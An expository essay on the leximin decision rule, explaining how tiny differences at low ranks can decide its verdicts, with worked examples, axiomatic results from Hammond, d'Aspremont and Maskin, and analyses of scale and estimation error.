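# When small differences between bad outcomes decide everything: the hypersensitivity of leximin

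## The leximin rule and why small differences can decide it

Leximin is a rule that ranks options by their worst outcomes, putting first the option whose worst outcome is best. If two options have equally bad worst outcomes, the rule compares their second-worst outcomes, then their third-worst, and so on until there is a difference. The name is short for "lexicographic maximin", because the rule works like alphabetical order, where the second letters of two words matter only if the first letters match. Economists and philosophers use leximin to compare ways of distributing well-being in a society, and to choose between actions when nobody can say how likely their outcomes are.

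A long-standing objection to leximin is that the first difference between two options, comparing from the worst outcome up, decides the ranking however small it is. A trivial improvement in a bad outcome can outweigh an enormous improvement in better ones. This property, called hypersensitivity, causes the most trouble when two options have the same worst outcome and differ only slightly in the second worst, because that slight difference then decides the choice.

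### Choosing without probabilities

In ordinary decision theory, a chooser weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability and takes the option with the highest total. Sometimes the chooser has no probabilities worth using, for example because the situation is new or because informed people disagree so widely that any figure would be a guess. Decision theorists call a choice a decision under ignorance when the chooser can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign a probability to any of them.

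The chooser has a set of options and a list of possible circumstances outside anyone's control, which textbooks call states or scenarios. Each option has an outcome in each circumstance. An outcome value is a number for how good an outcome is, with higher numbers for better outcomes.

Suppose a farmer must plant one of three crops and has no idea what the season will bring. The values below come from an abstract choice in *Minimizing Maximin* (Hubin, 1980), where they stood for amounts of goods, but they work equally well as outcome values.

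| Crop | Drought | Ordinary season | Good season |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| B | 4 | 22 | 36 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 36 |

Maximin is the rule that picks the option whose worst outcome is best. In *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, Sniedovich sums up the attitude behind it as assuming the worst in the face of uncertainty. The rule excludes crop B because its worst value is 4, while A and C never fall below 5. It ranks A and C equally, so the farmer may plant either.

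Leximin breaks the tie by listing each option's outcome values from worst to best and comparing the lists rank by rank, where an outcome's rank is its place in the list. The option with the higher value at the first rank where the lists differ is better. If the lists are identical, the options are equally good. Crop A's list is 5, 6, 8 and crop C's is 5, 5, 36. They first differ at the second rank, where A has 6 and C has 5, so the farmer plants A even though C's value in a good season is 28 points higher.

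Other rules for the same choice give different answers, and only leximin singles out A. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (Peres 2021) lists four rules that theorists have proposed for decisions under ignorance, including maximin. Laplace's principle of insufficient reason treats all the circumstances as equally probable, which gives crops A, B and C averages of about 6.3, 20.7 and 15.3. That ranks B first, C second and A last, the reverse of leximin's order. Savage's minimax regret, which minimizes the largest possible shortfall from the best choice for the season, also selects B. Hurwicz's rule takes a weighted mix of each option's best and worst values, and it selects C as long as both get some weight.

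### From one chooser to a whole society and back

Maximin entered decision theory as a rule for a single chooser. The mathematician Abraham Wald introduced it into statistics around 1940, and according to Sniedovich, models of this type were the mainstay of decision theory by the early 1950s. The philosopher John Rawls then applied the idea to justice. In his 1971 theory, he asked what principles people would agree to for their society if none of them knew what place in it they would occupy. In the economist John Harsanyi's (1975) account of the argument, in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, people in that position would follow maximin, and each would judge a society as if sure to end up as its worst-off member. The resulting standard, the difference principle, evaluates social arrangements by how the worst off fare under them, so the options are societies, and the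 people in them take the place of the circumstances a single chooser might face.

Ties can arise here too, and for those Rawls stated a lexical version, citing work that the economist Amartya Sen had published the year before. Shenoy and Martin (1983), in *Two interpretations of the difference principle in Rawls's theory of justice*, describe it as maximising first the welfare of the worst-off representative person, then, where that is equal, the welfare of the second worst-off, and so on up to the best-off. In a footnote to the 1975 review, Harsanyi described this version as the principle Rawls favoured where a more specific one was necessary. Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, defined it the same way in terms of utility and called it leximin, as social choice theorists already did. Tungodden and Vallentyne (2006), in *Who are the least advantaged?*, point out that readers generally take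 the difference principle to be leximin, whereas Rawls meant to give priority to the total or average benefit of a least advantaged group, which includes more people than the very worst off.

Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, also warned that the maximin criterion for distribution and the maximin rule for uncertainty are "two very different things", and set out to defend the first without relying on the second. The warning is fair, because somebody in an unequal society actually lives in the worst position and can complain about it, whereas only one of the possible outcomes facing a single chooser will happen. So a reason for putting the worst-off person first may not apply to choices under uncertainty, and some of the counterexamples may not transfer either.

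The same arithmetic can be applied to a single person choosing under ignorance. In *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, the economist Eric Maskin (1979) treated each possible circumstance as if it were a person, which turned a known theorem about societies into one about a single chooser. Maskin's chooser must be consistent from one set of options to another, and must never take an option if another does at least as well in every circumstance and better in one. The choice must not change when the circumstances are relabelled, or when a circumstance is added in which all the options do equally well. It may depend only on the order of the outcomes from worse to better, not on how far apart they are. Given enough distinct levels of outcome, only two rules meet all these conditions: leximin, and a mirror image of it that starts from the best outcomes and works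 down. A mild requirement of pessimism rules out the mirror image. Leximin has since entered textbooks as a rule for single choosers, including Peterson's *An Introduction to Decision Theory*, which covers it alongside maximin in the chapter on decisions under ignorance.

A society has a definite number of members, but when leximin is applied to circumstances instead of persons, the chooser decides how finely to divide them, and that decision can change which option wins. Suppose option X is worth 1 in rain and 3 in sun, while option Y is worth 2 in rain and 1 in sun. The worst values tie at 1, and X wins at the second rank by 3 to 2. Now count morning rain and afternoon rain as separate circumstances, with the same values as before. X's list becomes 1, 1, 3 and Y's becomes 1, 2, 2, so Y wins. Splitting a circumstance this way doesn't affect maximin, because repeating a value never changes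 which value is lowest. Maskin thinks that the condition ruling out this kind of reversal captures the idea of complete ignorance better than any other, and it is not among the conditions that lead to leximin. Anyone applying leximin to possible outcomes therefore has to settle the list of circumstances beforehand, for reasons unrelated to which option the list will favour.

### Why the size of a difference drops out

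The objection about small differences developed mainly in the debate over distribution among people. It also applies to one person's possible outcomes, because it depends only on how the rule compares two lists. In the earlier example, crops A and C tie at 5 in a drought. If A's value in an ordinary season falls from 6 to 5.001 and C's value in a good season rises from 36 to 36,000, leximin still ranks A first. The farmer gives up 35,992 points in a good season to gain a thousandth of a point in an ordinary one, and no further increase in C's good-season value would reverse the ranking.

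A small change in one value can also reverse leximin's choice. Sniedovich's tutorial contains two versions of a table with five scenarios, identical except for one entry. In the first version, one alternative has the values 4, 4, 5, 6, 9 from worst to best and another has 4, 5, 7, 8, 8. Leximin favours the second alternative, by 5 to 4 at the second rank. In the other version, the second alternative's lowest value is 3 instead of 4, so leximin favours the first alternative. A drop from 4 to 3.999 would have the same effect. The second alternative would still be ahead by 1, 2 and 2 points at the second, third and fourth ranks, but leximin ignores those ranks once the first rank differs.

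In his lecture, Sen attributes the problem to leximin's lack of concern with "how much" questions. Suppose two people could have utilities of (3, 2), (4, 1) or (10, 1). Leximin ranks (3, 2) above both alternatives and treats the two comparisons alike, although the better-off person loses one unit in the first and seven in the second for the same one-unit gain to the other person.

An earlier article, *Rawls versus Bentham* (Sen 1974), proposes a test for rules of distribution. Suppose a little is taken from the worst-off person and given to somebody slightly better off, who also receives a large sum taken from somebody much richer. A rule passes if this double transfer counts as an improvement in at least one case, however extreme the amounts. Maximin and leximin fail, because the worst-off person always loses something. Sen showed that other rules can pass while still taking account of who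 is badly off, so concern for the badly off does not require refusing every such trade.

Because leximin ignores the size of differences, it needs only the order of the outcomes, which people can often agree on even when they can't agree on numbers. Maskin notes that the standard way of putting numbers on preferences relies on axioms about lotteries, and that it is a bit odd to demand those axioms in a theory meant to do without probabilities. If a chooser knows only that one outcome is worse than another, there are no grounds for calling the difference small. The objection that small differences can decide the choice therefore applies only when people can say at least roughly how far apart the outcomes are. In many practical cases they can, and following leximin then means ignoring that knowledge.

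### Size is one complaint, probability another

Readers of Harsanyi's review usually remember a different example. Somebody living in New York has two job offers, a tedious and badly paid one in the city and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying there the next day, with a very small chance of dying in a crash. The worst outcome of staying is a bad job and the worst outcome of going is death, so maximin requires taking the New York job, however unlikely the crash and however much better the Chicago job. Harsanyi thought this highly irrational and added that anyone who followed the rule could never cross a street.

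Leximin gives the same answer, with no tie to break, because the two options differ at the first rank. The difference there, between a dull job and death, is very large. The verdict is absurd because the death is so improbable. If the chance of a crash were one in two, staying in New York would be sensible. Crops A and C in the altered example are the opposite case. Even if drought, an ordinary season and a good season are equally probable, planting A is a bad choice, because the farmer gives up an enormous amount to gain a thousandth of a point.

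A remedy for the complaint about improbable outcomes need not resolve the complaint about small differences. A chooser could ignore every outcome too improbable to take seriously, which would deal with the plane crash, and still find two options that tie at the worst remaining outcome and differ very slightly at the next. Under leximin, that slight difference would decide the choice. Harsanyi also objected to small differences being decisive, in cases where a very slight benefit to the worst-off person overrides the most important interests of everyone else. Hypersensitivity is this second complaint, and it would stand even if every outcome were a serious possibility.

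Decisions about advanced AI can take this form. Suppose that racing (developing the technology as fast as possible) and pausing (halting development for a time) could each end in human extinction, and that nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes. The worst outcomes tie, so leximin compares the policies by their second-worst outcomes, which may be almost equally bad.

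## How to find the difference that decides and what is given up for it

To judge a leximin verdict, a chooser needs to know how large the deciding difference was and what the winning option costs at the other ranks. Both figures come from the sorted lists. For any two options:

1. List each option's outcome values from worst to best.
2. Compare the lists rank by rank from the worst up, and stop at the first rank where they differ. This is the deciding rank, and the option with the higher value there wins.
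3. Record the size of the difference at that rank. This is the gap.
4. Add up each option's values at the ranks above the deciding one, and subtract the winner's total from the loser's. This is the forgone difference. If it is zero or negative, the winner gives up nothing on balance.
5. Divide the forgone difference by the gap. The result is the exchange rate, the number of points the winner gives up for each point it gains at the deciding rank.

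Let X = (0, 10, 1000) and Y = (0, 11, 12). Both lists have 0 at the first rank. At the second rank, Y has 11 and X has 10, so leximin picks Y because of a difference of 1. Choosing Y gives up 1000 − 12 = 988 at the third rank, so the exchange rate is 988 units lost per unit gained.

The difference between the two options' totals equals the forgone difference minus the gap. A chooser who treated all the circumstances as equally probable would therefore agree with leximin when the exchange rate is below 1 and disagree when it is above 1. Here X averages about 337 and Y about 8.

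Sorting the values discards where each one came from. Endriss (2010), in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, divides four goods among three people in two ways, one giving them utilities of 10, 28 and 25 and the other 40, 0 and 25. The sorted lists are 10, 25, 28 and 0, 25, 40, so the first division wins at the lowest rank with a gap of 10 and an exchange rate of 1.2. If the group switches from the second division to the first, one person loses 30, another gains 28 and the third stays at 25, so nobody gains 10. The gap compares values at the same rank, which may belong to different people, just as one crop's worst season may be a drought and another's a flood.

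The figures also depend on which circumstances are in the list. Suppose option P is worth 1 or 9 and option Q is worth 2 or 3. Leximin picks Q, with a gap of 1 and an exchange rate of 6. If we add a circumstance in which both options are worth 1.1, P's list becomes 1, 1.1, 9 and Q's becomes 1.1, 2, 3. Leximin still picks Q, but the gap shrinks to 0.1 and the exchange rate rises to 51. An exchange rate therefore means little until the chooser has settled the list of circumstances.

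Small changes to X and Y have very uneven effects:

| Change | Deciding rank | Leximin picks | Gap | Forgone difference | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | Y | 1 | 988 | 988 |
| X's 10 becomes 10.99 | 2 | Y | 0.01 | 988 | 98,800 |
| X's 10 becomes 11.01 | 2 | X | 0.01 | none | – |
| X's 0 becomes −0.001 | 1 | Y | 0.001 | 987 | 987,000 |
| Y's 0 becomes −0.001 | 1 | X | 0.001 | none | – |

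As X's second-worst value rises towards 11, the exchange rate for choosing Y increases sharply, and it is highest just before the choice switches to X. Switching the choice this way takes a change as large as the original gap, but lowering Y's worst value by even a billionth of a point also switches it.

These effects come from two separate properties. Under both maximin and leximin, the exchange rate has no upper limit. Leximin, unlike maximin, is also discontinuous, meaning that an arbitrarily small change can reverse a strict preference.

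### Why the exchange rate has no upper limit

If X's best value were a million instead of 1000, leximin would still pick Y, at an exchange rate of 999,988. Maximin is also hypersensitive once the shared 0 is removed from both lists. It picks (11, 12) over (10, 1000), where the rate is again 988. *Extreme inequality aversion without separability* associates extreme inequality aversion with the whole class of rules that give priority to the worst off.

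The condition behind it is Hammond equity, named after the economist Peter Hammond. Suppose two states of a society differ for only two people. In the second state, the worse off of the two has more and the better off has less, but they have not changed places. Hammond equity requires the second state to be at least as good as the first, however much each person gains or loses. Bosmans and Ooghe (2013) write in *A characterization of maximin* that the condition favours a transfer from the better off to the worse off "irrespective of how leaky the transfer is". The move from X to Y is a very leaky transfer. One person stays at 0, another falls from 1000 to 12, and only 1 of the 988 units lost reaches the person who started at 10.

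According to Bosmans and Ooghe, Hammond showed in 1976 that leximin is the only rule that satisfies Hammond equity, anonymity and strong Pareto. Anonymity means that it doesn't matter who holds which position. Strong Pareto means that raising someone's welfare without lowering anyone else's is an improvement. A proof by d'Aspremont (1985), in *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings*, shows how the conditions combine. We can compare (10, 1000) with (11, 12) by way of an intermediate pair, (10.2, 10.5). Hammond equity makes this pair at least as good as (10, 1000), because the lower value has risen and the higher one has fallen. Strong Pareto makes (11, 12) better than the intermediate pair, because both values are higher. So (11, 12) is better than (10, 1000). The same steps work with a billion in place of 1000, or with 10.000001 in place of 11.

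D'Aspremont finds that a rule that follows leximin in every two-person conflict must follow it in all larger ones. Accepting leximin only for two-person conflicts therefore does not avoid cases where an almost imperceptible loss to one person blocks an enormous gain for many. For example, suppose welfare levels change from (10, 1000, 1000) to (10.5, 12, 1000) and then to (11, 12, 12). Each step affects two people and satisfies Hammond equity, yet together the steps take 1,976 units from two people and give 1 unit to the third. With a million better-off people, the chain would divide the one-unit gain into a million parts. Hammond (1979) proved a general result of this kind in *Equity in Two Person Situations*. If choices are equitable whenever all but two people are indifferent, they are equitable everywhere, provided that people's welfare can take any pattern and that the choice between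 two options does not depend on what else is available.

One reason to accept so strong a condition is that the chooser may know only the order of the values. In the conflict between (10, 1000) and (11, 12), choosing (11, 12) would give the worse-off person 1 more and the better-off person 988 less. In a conflict between (10, 1000) and (998, 999), choosing (998, 999) would give the worse-off person 988 more and the better-off person 1 less, and most people would probably approve. Replacing 11 with 998 and 12 with 999 turns the first conflict into the second without changing the order of the four values. A rule that uses only this order, and ignores people whom the choice does not affect, must therefore favour the same person in both conflicts. If it ranks (998, 999) above (10, 1000), it must also rank (11, 12) above (10, 1000).

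D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, call always siding with the worse-off person "extremist equity". They describe leximin as making a dictator of the least favoured rank at which two options differ. They acknowledge that leximin requires less information than adding up welfare, but consider this advantage illusory once any comparisons between people are allowed. Their view seems right for X and Y, whose descriptions include the sizes of the differences.

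In Hammond's defence, Bosmans and Ooghe cite his later remark that the condition is demanding only if differences in welfare, as well as levels, can be compared between people. If the numbers in X and Y showed only order, X's 1000 could just as well be 13, and the exchange rate would fall from 988 to 1.

Hammond equity can also favour the more unequal distribution. Bosmans and Ooghe compare (10, 100, 1000, 1000) with (11, 11, 1000, 1000). Hammond equity favours the second, in which one person gains 1 and another loses 89. But the second is more unequal by the Gini coefficient and several other standard measures. The two poorest people's share of the total falls from 110 out of 2,110 to 22 out of 2,022. Bosmans and Ooghe propose a weaker condition that applies only when one person is worst off and everyone else has equal welfare. It avoids this conflict with the inequality measures, but it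 still sets no limit on how much the others can lose for a small gain to the worst-off person. Under this condition, (11, 12, 12) is at least as good as (10, 1000, 1000).

Principles that sound much more moderate can also lead to leximin. Sakamoto (2023), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Satisfy the Principles*, starts from the idea that nobody should have to make a great sacrifice for slight benefits to many others. In the strong version, for any gain to a worse-off person, there is some smaller loss that any number of better-off people should bear to provide it, as long as they remain better off. Leximin is the only rule that satisfies this version together with anonymity, strong Pareto and the requirement that copying the whole population the same number of times never changes a ranking. The starting principle allows only small losses for each large gain,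 but combined with the other requirements it implies the unlimited priority of Hammond equity.

For a single chooser, Hammond equity applies to two circumstances instead of two people. It then requires that any improvement in the worse circumstance, however slight, outweighs any loss in the better one, so long as the worse one stays worse.

### Why a tiny change can reverse the choice

A complete ranking is continuous if every strict preference still holds after any small enough change to the values. Maximin is continuous. Suppose one option's worst value is higher than another's by some amount. If every value in both options changes by less than half that amount, the first option still has the higher worst value, because an option's worst value cannot move by more than the largest change to any of its values. For example, maximin ranks (11, 12) above (10, 1000), and it still does if every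 value changes by less than half a point.

Leximin is not continuous. It ranks X = (0, 10, 1000) above (−0.1, 11, 12), (−0.01, 11, 12), (−0.001, 11, 12) and every later list in this sequence. The lists get arbitrarily close to Y = (0, 11, 12), yet leximin ranks Y above X. Maximin ranks X and Y equally, and it ranks X higher after any drop in Y's worst value. A continuous rule can break a tie in this way, but an arbitrarily small change can't switch it from ranking Y strictly above X to ranking X strictly above Y.

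Leximin's discontinuity can reverse even a choice that gave up nothing. Suppose the options are (0, 1000, 1000) and (0, 1, 1). The first is better at two ranks and worse at none, so leximin picks it, in line with common sense. If the first option's worst value drops by a millionth, leximin picks (0, 1, 1) instead, giving up 1,998 points to avoid a loss of one millionth. Maximin would also pick (0, 1, 1) after the change, but it ranked the two options equally before, so the change doesn't reverse a strict preference.

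A different way of breaking ties would not remove the discontinuity, because any rule that always prefers the option with the higher worst value and breaks even one tie is discontinuous. Suppose such a rule strictly prefers one of two options whose worst values are equal. If we subtract any amount, however tiny, from every value of the preferred option, its worst value becomes the lower of the two and the rule prefers the other option.

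Bosmans and Ooghe use a similar argument to prove that maximin is the only rule that satisfies continuity, anonymity, Hammond equity and weak Pareto, which says that raising everyone's welfare is an improvement. Miyagishima (2010), in *A characterization of the maximin social ordering*, had derived maximin without assuming anonymity, but Bosmans and Ooghe point out that this works only if the rule can compare every pair of options. In their own proof, two options with equal worst values must be equally good, whatever their other values. Continuity therefore requires giving up a lot. Maximin treats X and Y as equally good, which some people may not mind, but it also treats (0, 1, 1) and (0, 1000, 1000) as equally good.

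Maskin's theorems on choice under ignorance show another way to get continuity, which is to require it in place of two of the conditions that single out leximin: that only order matters and that the chooser is mildly pessimistic. If the values come from preferences over lotteries, only Laplace's equal-probability rule remains, and it would pick X. A chooser who keeps the conditions about order and pessimism can also have continuity, but only with maximin. This requires weakening the condition on dominated options, so that an option may count as equal to one that is never worse and sometimes better. It also requires that splitting a circumstance into several identical ones never matters.

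Discontinuity does no harm when the relevant differences are large. Goswami, Mitra and Debapriya Sen (2021), in *A characterization of lexicographic preferences*, study rules that compare options on the most important attribute first, then on the next, and so on. Their example is two Samsung phones, one at $479.99 and the other at $599.99 with more storage and a better camera. A buyer who puts price first takes the cheaper phone, and would still take it if the more expensive one became slightly cheaper. If both phones cost the same, though, this buyer would take the one with more storage, and cutting the other's price by one cent would reverse the choice. Goswami and colleagues call a preference mildly continuous if it survives small changes whenever two options differ on every attribute. Leximin has the corresponding property for ranks, because two lists that differ at every rank already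 differ at the first, but a small change can reverse its choice when the lists tie there.

A chooser who can adjust an option gradually may not have to jump from one option to a very different one, as a chooser with only two fixed options might. If two people share 10 units, leximin gives each of them 5, and if the total rises to 10.1, it gives each of them 5.05. In *A New Approach to Fair Distribution of Welfare*, Babaioff and Feige (2019) prove something similar for a lexicographic rule that shares out gains through payments, for example among students who rent a flat together and must allocate the rooms. Under certain conditions, a small change in how much the students value the rooms changes the solution only slightly.

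### Why no single score can represent leximin

A score for a rule assigns each list of values a real number, so that one list gets a higher number than another exactly when the rule ranks it higher. The worst value in a list is a score for maximin. Endriss notes that leximin has no such score, citing a result in a 1988 book by Hervé Moulin.

Suppose every list had a real-number score, with higher scores for lists that leximin ranks higher. For every real number t, leximin ranks (t, t + 2) above (t, t + 1), so there is an interval between their scores. For any larger number u, the lists (u, u + 1) and (u, u + 2) both have a higher worst value than the two lists for t, so both have higher scores. The whole interval for u therefore lies above the whole interval for t, and no two intervals overlap.

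Every interval contains at least one rational number (a ratio of whole numbers). Choosing one from each interval would assign a different rational number to every real number. This is impossible because the rational numbers are countable, meaning that one can arrange them in a sequence, and Cantor proved that the real numbers are not. So the score cannot exist. The argument extends to longer lists if we fill every remaining place with t + 2, or with u + 2 for the second pair.

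The result depends on allowing every real number as a value. If each list has three values, all whole numbers from 0 to 1000, a single score can reproduce leximin's ranking. The score is the worst value times 1001 squared, plus the second-worst times 1001, plus the best. X scores 11,010 and Y scores 11,023, so Y wins, as leximin requires. Leximin is still just as sensitive, because the multipliers build in the priority of the lower ranks. If the values came in hundredths, there would be 100,001 possible levels, and the multipliers would have to be correspondingly larger. They grow without limit as measurement gets finer.

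Recent work on infinite sequences, which economists use to compare the welfare of endless generations, finds a similar limit on which rules can have a score. *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (2026) constructs a score for a lexicographic order by finding a countable set of markers that separates any two sequences the order ranks differently. Leximin over the real numbers has no such set, because each of the uncountably many intervals in the proof above would need its own marker. *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders satisfying consequentialist equity* (2026) finds that, for rules satisfying a strict version of Hammond equity, a score is possible exactly when the set of possible values is countable. The paper also stresses that a rule can be explicit without having a score. Leximin is such a rule, since anyone can carry out the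 five steps, but a programmer who needs one number to maximise has to restrict the values to a grid or accept an approximation.

### Why an exact tie at the worst rank is the most fragile case

When two lists differ at the first rank, changes smaller than half the gap there cannot reverse the verdict. When they tie at the first rank, an arbitrarily small change there can reverse it, however large the gap at the second rank. Suppose Y were (0, 900, 901) instead of (0, 11, 12). Leximin would pick Y over X = (0, 10, 1000), gaining 890 points at the second rank and giving up only 99 at the third, and comparing averages would also favor Y. But if Y's worst value were a millionth of a point lower, leximin would pick X, giving up a net 791 points over the other two ranks to avoid that loss.

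Leximin looks past the worst outcomes only if they are exactly equal, since it treats even a difference of a millionth as decisive. Someone who judges two worst outcomes to be about equally bad and moves on to the second-worst is no longer applying leximin. They are using a tolerance band, even if nobody has specified its width.

A tie is secure when the worst outcome of both options is the same outcome, because any revision of its value changes both lists equally. It is much less secure when the worst outcomes are different and their estimated values happen to agree, because even a slight error in either estimate can hide a difference at the first rank. Leximin would decide by that difference, however large the gap at the second rank.

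## How to check that the difference is real and measurable

An exchange rate of 988 is meaningful only if the numbers measure how far apart the outcomes are as well as their order. The estimates must also be accurate enough to rank the outcomes correctly. A chooser should check both before accepting or objecting to a leximin verdict.

### Does the scale measure size?

Take X = (0, 10, 1000) and Y = (0, 11, 12) again, and add 5,000 to every value of 11 or more.

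| Values | X | Y | Gap | Forgone difference | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 10, 1000 | 0, 11, 12 | 1 | 988 | 988 |
| Rescaled | 0, 10, 6000 | 0, 5011, 5012 | 5,001 | 988 | about 0.2 |

The outcomes are still in the same order, so leximin still picks Y at the second rank. But anyone who saw only the rescaled values would have no objection, because Y now gains 5,001 points and loses 988.

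Leximin's ranking stays the same under any rescaling of this kind, where we apply the same strictly increasing function to every value. D'Aspremont calls this property co-ordinality. Far fewer rescalings preserve the exchange rate. It stays at 988 if we multiply every value by the same positive number and add a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, because the gap and the forgone difference then change in the same proportion. So the objection needs a scale like temperature, on which differences are comparable. When the values belong to different people, they must also share a unit.

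A defender of leximin can argue that without such a scale nobody can state the objection. Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, explains why many economists doubted that one exists. They reasoned that a person's choices are the only evidence of that person's utility, and any set of numbers that puts the options in the same order predicts the same choices. Maximin needs only a ranking of people's positions, while adding up utilities needs a common unit, so Arrow calls Rawls's system "epistemologically less demanding". Rawls counted this as an advantage, because he thought it was enough to identify the least favoured person and work out what that person would rationally prefer.

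If we know only the order of outcomes, and not the size of the differences between them, we can't avoid the problem by switching rules. D'Aspremont presents a theorem about rules that use only this order, treat everyone alike and count any gain without a loss as an improvement. Under every such rule, there is some rank at which any difference overrides the differences at all other ranks. That rank need not be the worst one, but a tiny difference there can still decide the choice.

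D'Aspremont's survey also explains the contrast between leximin and adding up welfare by the information each uses. Under one set of conditions, leximin is the only possible rule if we can compare levels of welfare but not gains, and adding up welfare is the only possible rule if the reverse is true. D'Aspremont calls this conclusion disturbing. But it helps a defender of leximin, because it makes hypersensitivity a consequence of having little information, and a critic who wants a better rule has to supply more.

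Harsanyi thought that we usually have the information needed to compare different people's utility. In a footnote to his counterexamples, he grants that they presuppose such comparisons, "at least in a rough and ready sense". But people make these comparisons all the time, when they decide which friend most needs their help or which group would benefit most from public money. Harsanyi admits that these judgements are often wrong, yet in many cases competent observers reasonably agree. His theoretical argument is that the same psychological laws govern everyone's preferences. To compare my situation with yours, I ask how well off I would be in your circumstances, with your body and your life history.

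Rough comparisons are enough when the exchange rate is extreme. Suppose the critic estimated a rate of 988 but overestimated the forgone difference tenfold and underestimated the gap tenfold. The true rate would then be about 10, which is still high. If the estimated rate were 3, errors of that size could easily reverse the conclusion.

A single chooser can test the scale with hypothetical lotteries. Suppose they can have either an outcome worth 11 for certain or a gamble that gives an outcome worth 1000 with probability p and an outcome worth 10 otherwise. If the original numbers measure size in the sense used for expected utility, the chooser should take the gamble whenever p is above 1 in 990. On the rescaled numbers, p would have to be above 83%. If someone would take the gamble at one chance in a hundred, there is a clear sense in which the gap between 10 and 11 is small for them. The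 test works even if nobody can assign probabilities to the real circumstances, because the lottery's probabilities are stipulated.

Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about whether such answers measure anything that matters morally. Rawls objected that they mainly reveal attitudes to gambling. Harsanyi replied that they show how much importance people attach to their goals. For example, someone who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000 must value the $1,000 at least a thousand times as much as the $5. Arrow at first denied that the lottery scale had any relevance to welfare, but changed his view in light of an argument by Harsanyi and the economist William Vickrey. On their argument, people who choose a policy as though they had an equal chance of being any member of society will judge it by expected utility on that scale. A defender of leximin can still reject the assumption of equal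 chances, and so reject this reason for using the scale.

Another way to measure the size of a difference is to count the smallest steps a person can notice between the two outcomes. D'Aspremont repeats an example from Luce and Raiffa that shows the weakness of this method. Two voters disagree about which of two available candidates should win, and they also rank 98 unavailable ones. One voter makes fine distinctions and places all 98 between the two available candidates, so 99 steps separate them. The other cares about a single issue and sorts everyone into two camps, so only one step separates them. The first voter's preference therefore counts for 99 times as much, although nothing suggests it is stronger.

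A defender of leximin who insists that differences have no size can't praise it for securing large gains for the worst off, or reassure people that it will demand only small sacrifices. It can also be hard to tell who is worse off. Arrow imagines a person with haemophilia who needs about $4,000 of treatment a year to be nearly as safe from bleeding as other people. To decide whether this person is worse off than someone healthy but poorer, we have to weigh health against money, which Arrow considers as difficult in principle as comparing people's utilities.

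The critic has to say where the scale comes from and accept that the objection is no more reliable than the scale. Even an excellent scale does not refute leximin, because the critic still has to argue that the size of a difference ought to count. One result d'Aspremont surveys assumes that both levels and gains are comparable, and leximin still meets all the conditions, as do rules based on the total.

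### Are the estimates accurate enough?

Even on a good scale, the values are usually estimates. *Leximax Approximations and Representative Cohort Selection* (Henzinger, Peale and colleagues, 2022) studies how to choose a committee or panel that represents several groups when it may be hard to estimate how well each candidate would represent each group. In one of its examples, the first option gives two groups utilities of 0 and 1, and the second gives both groups 0.01, so leximin picks the second. If the estimates could be off by as little as 0.01, the first might be the true leximin choice, and it would give the better-off group 1 instead of 0.01.

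We can calculate how often errors of a given size reverse the order of two outcomes. Let g be the true gap between them. Suppose each estimate has its own independent error, which follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation σ, so that about two-thirds of estimates fall within σ of the true value. The difference between the two estimates then averages g and has a standard deviation of σ√2. This gives

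P(wrong order) = Φ(−g / (σ√2)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z.

With a gap of 1 and a standard deviation of 10, the probability that the estimates rank the two values wrongly is Φ(−0.07), or about 47%, which is hardly better than a coin toss. With a gap of 30, it is Φ(−2.12), or about 2%. Averaging independent estimates helps because it divides the standard deviation by the square root of their number. To reduce the 47% to 5%, though, the chooser would need about 540 independent estimates of each value, and estimates that all rely on the same mistaken assumption are not independent.

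The formula applies to two particular outcomes, but leximin also has to sort each option's outcomes, and sorting noisy estimates introduces a bias. Suppose option S is worth (0, 100, 100) and option T is worth (1, 1, 1). Leximin should pick T, because its worst outcome is better by 1. If every estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10, S's lowest estimate is almost always the one for its worst outcome and averages about 0. T's lowest estimate is the lowest of three similar ones and averages about −7.5. Leximin then picks T only about 28% of the time, which is worse than chance. An option with several outcomes near the bottom looks worse than it is, because at least one of their estimates is likely to be much too low.

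A defender of leximin who relies on order alone can't use the formula, because neither a standard deviation of 10 points nor a gap of 1 point has any meaning when only the order counts. They still have to show that they know the order. One way is to ask many people, independently, which of the two outcomes is worse. If their errors were as large as in the first calculation, about 53% would answer correctly, and it would take roughly 1,200 answers to distinguish that result from an even split. If the answers divide evenly, the defender has no known order to apply leximin to.

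### Why errors at the worst rank matter more

Leximin considers the worst rank first, so a mistake there can change everything above it. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) examines prediction systems that minimise the error rate of the worst-served group, then that of the next group, and so on. It shows that an arbitrarily small mistake about the first group's lowest achievable error rate can greatly raise or lower the error rates of later groups. In one example, such a mistake cuts the second group's error rate from 0.5 to 0.25, which can substantially raise the third group's.

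Independent errors do the most harm when the worst outcomes are exactly tied. If the chooser estimates two equally bad worst outcomes separately, the estimates will almost never agree, and the option with the higher one wins at the first rank. By symmetry, each option wins half the time, whatever the gap at the second rank. More precise estimates can reveal any real gap, however small, but they don't help with a tie, because with g = 0 the formula gives 50% for every positive σ, even a billionth of a point.

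Errors that affect both options equally cancel out when the options are compared. If each estimate's error has standard deviation σ and the two errors have correlation ρ, the error in the difference has standard deviation σ√(2(1 − ρ)), compared with σ√2 when the errors are independent. The table below shows how often the estimates put two outcomes in the wrong order when σ is 10. For the exact tie, it shows how often the estimates put a given option ahead.

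| Correlation between errors | Exact tie | Gap of 1 | Gap of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 50% | 47% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 41% | under 0.1% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 24% | under 0.1% |
| 0.999 | 50% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 (identical) | tie preserved | 0% | 0% |

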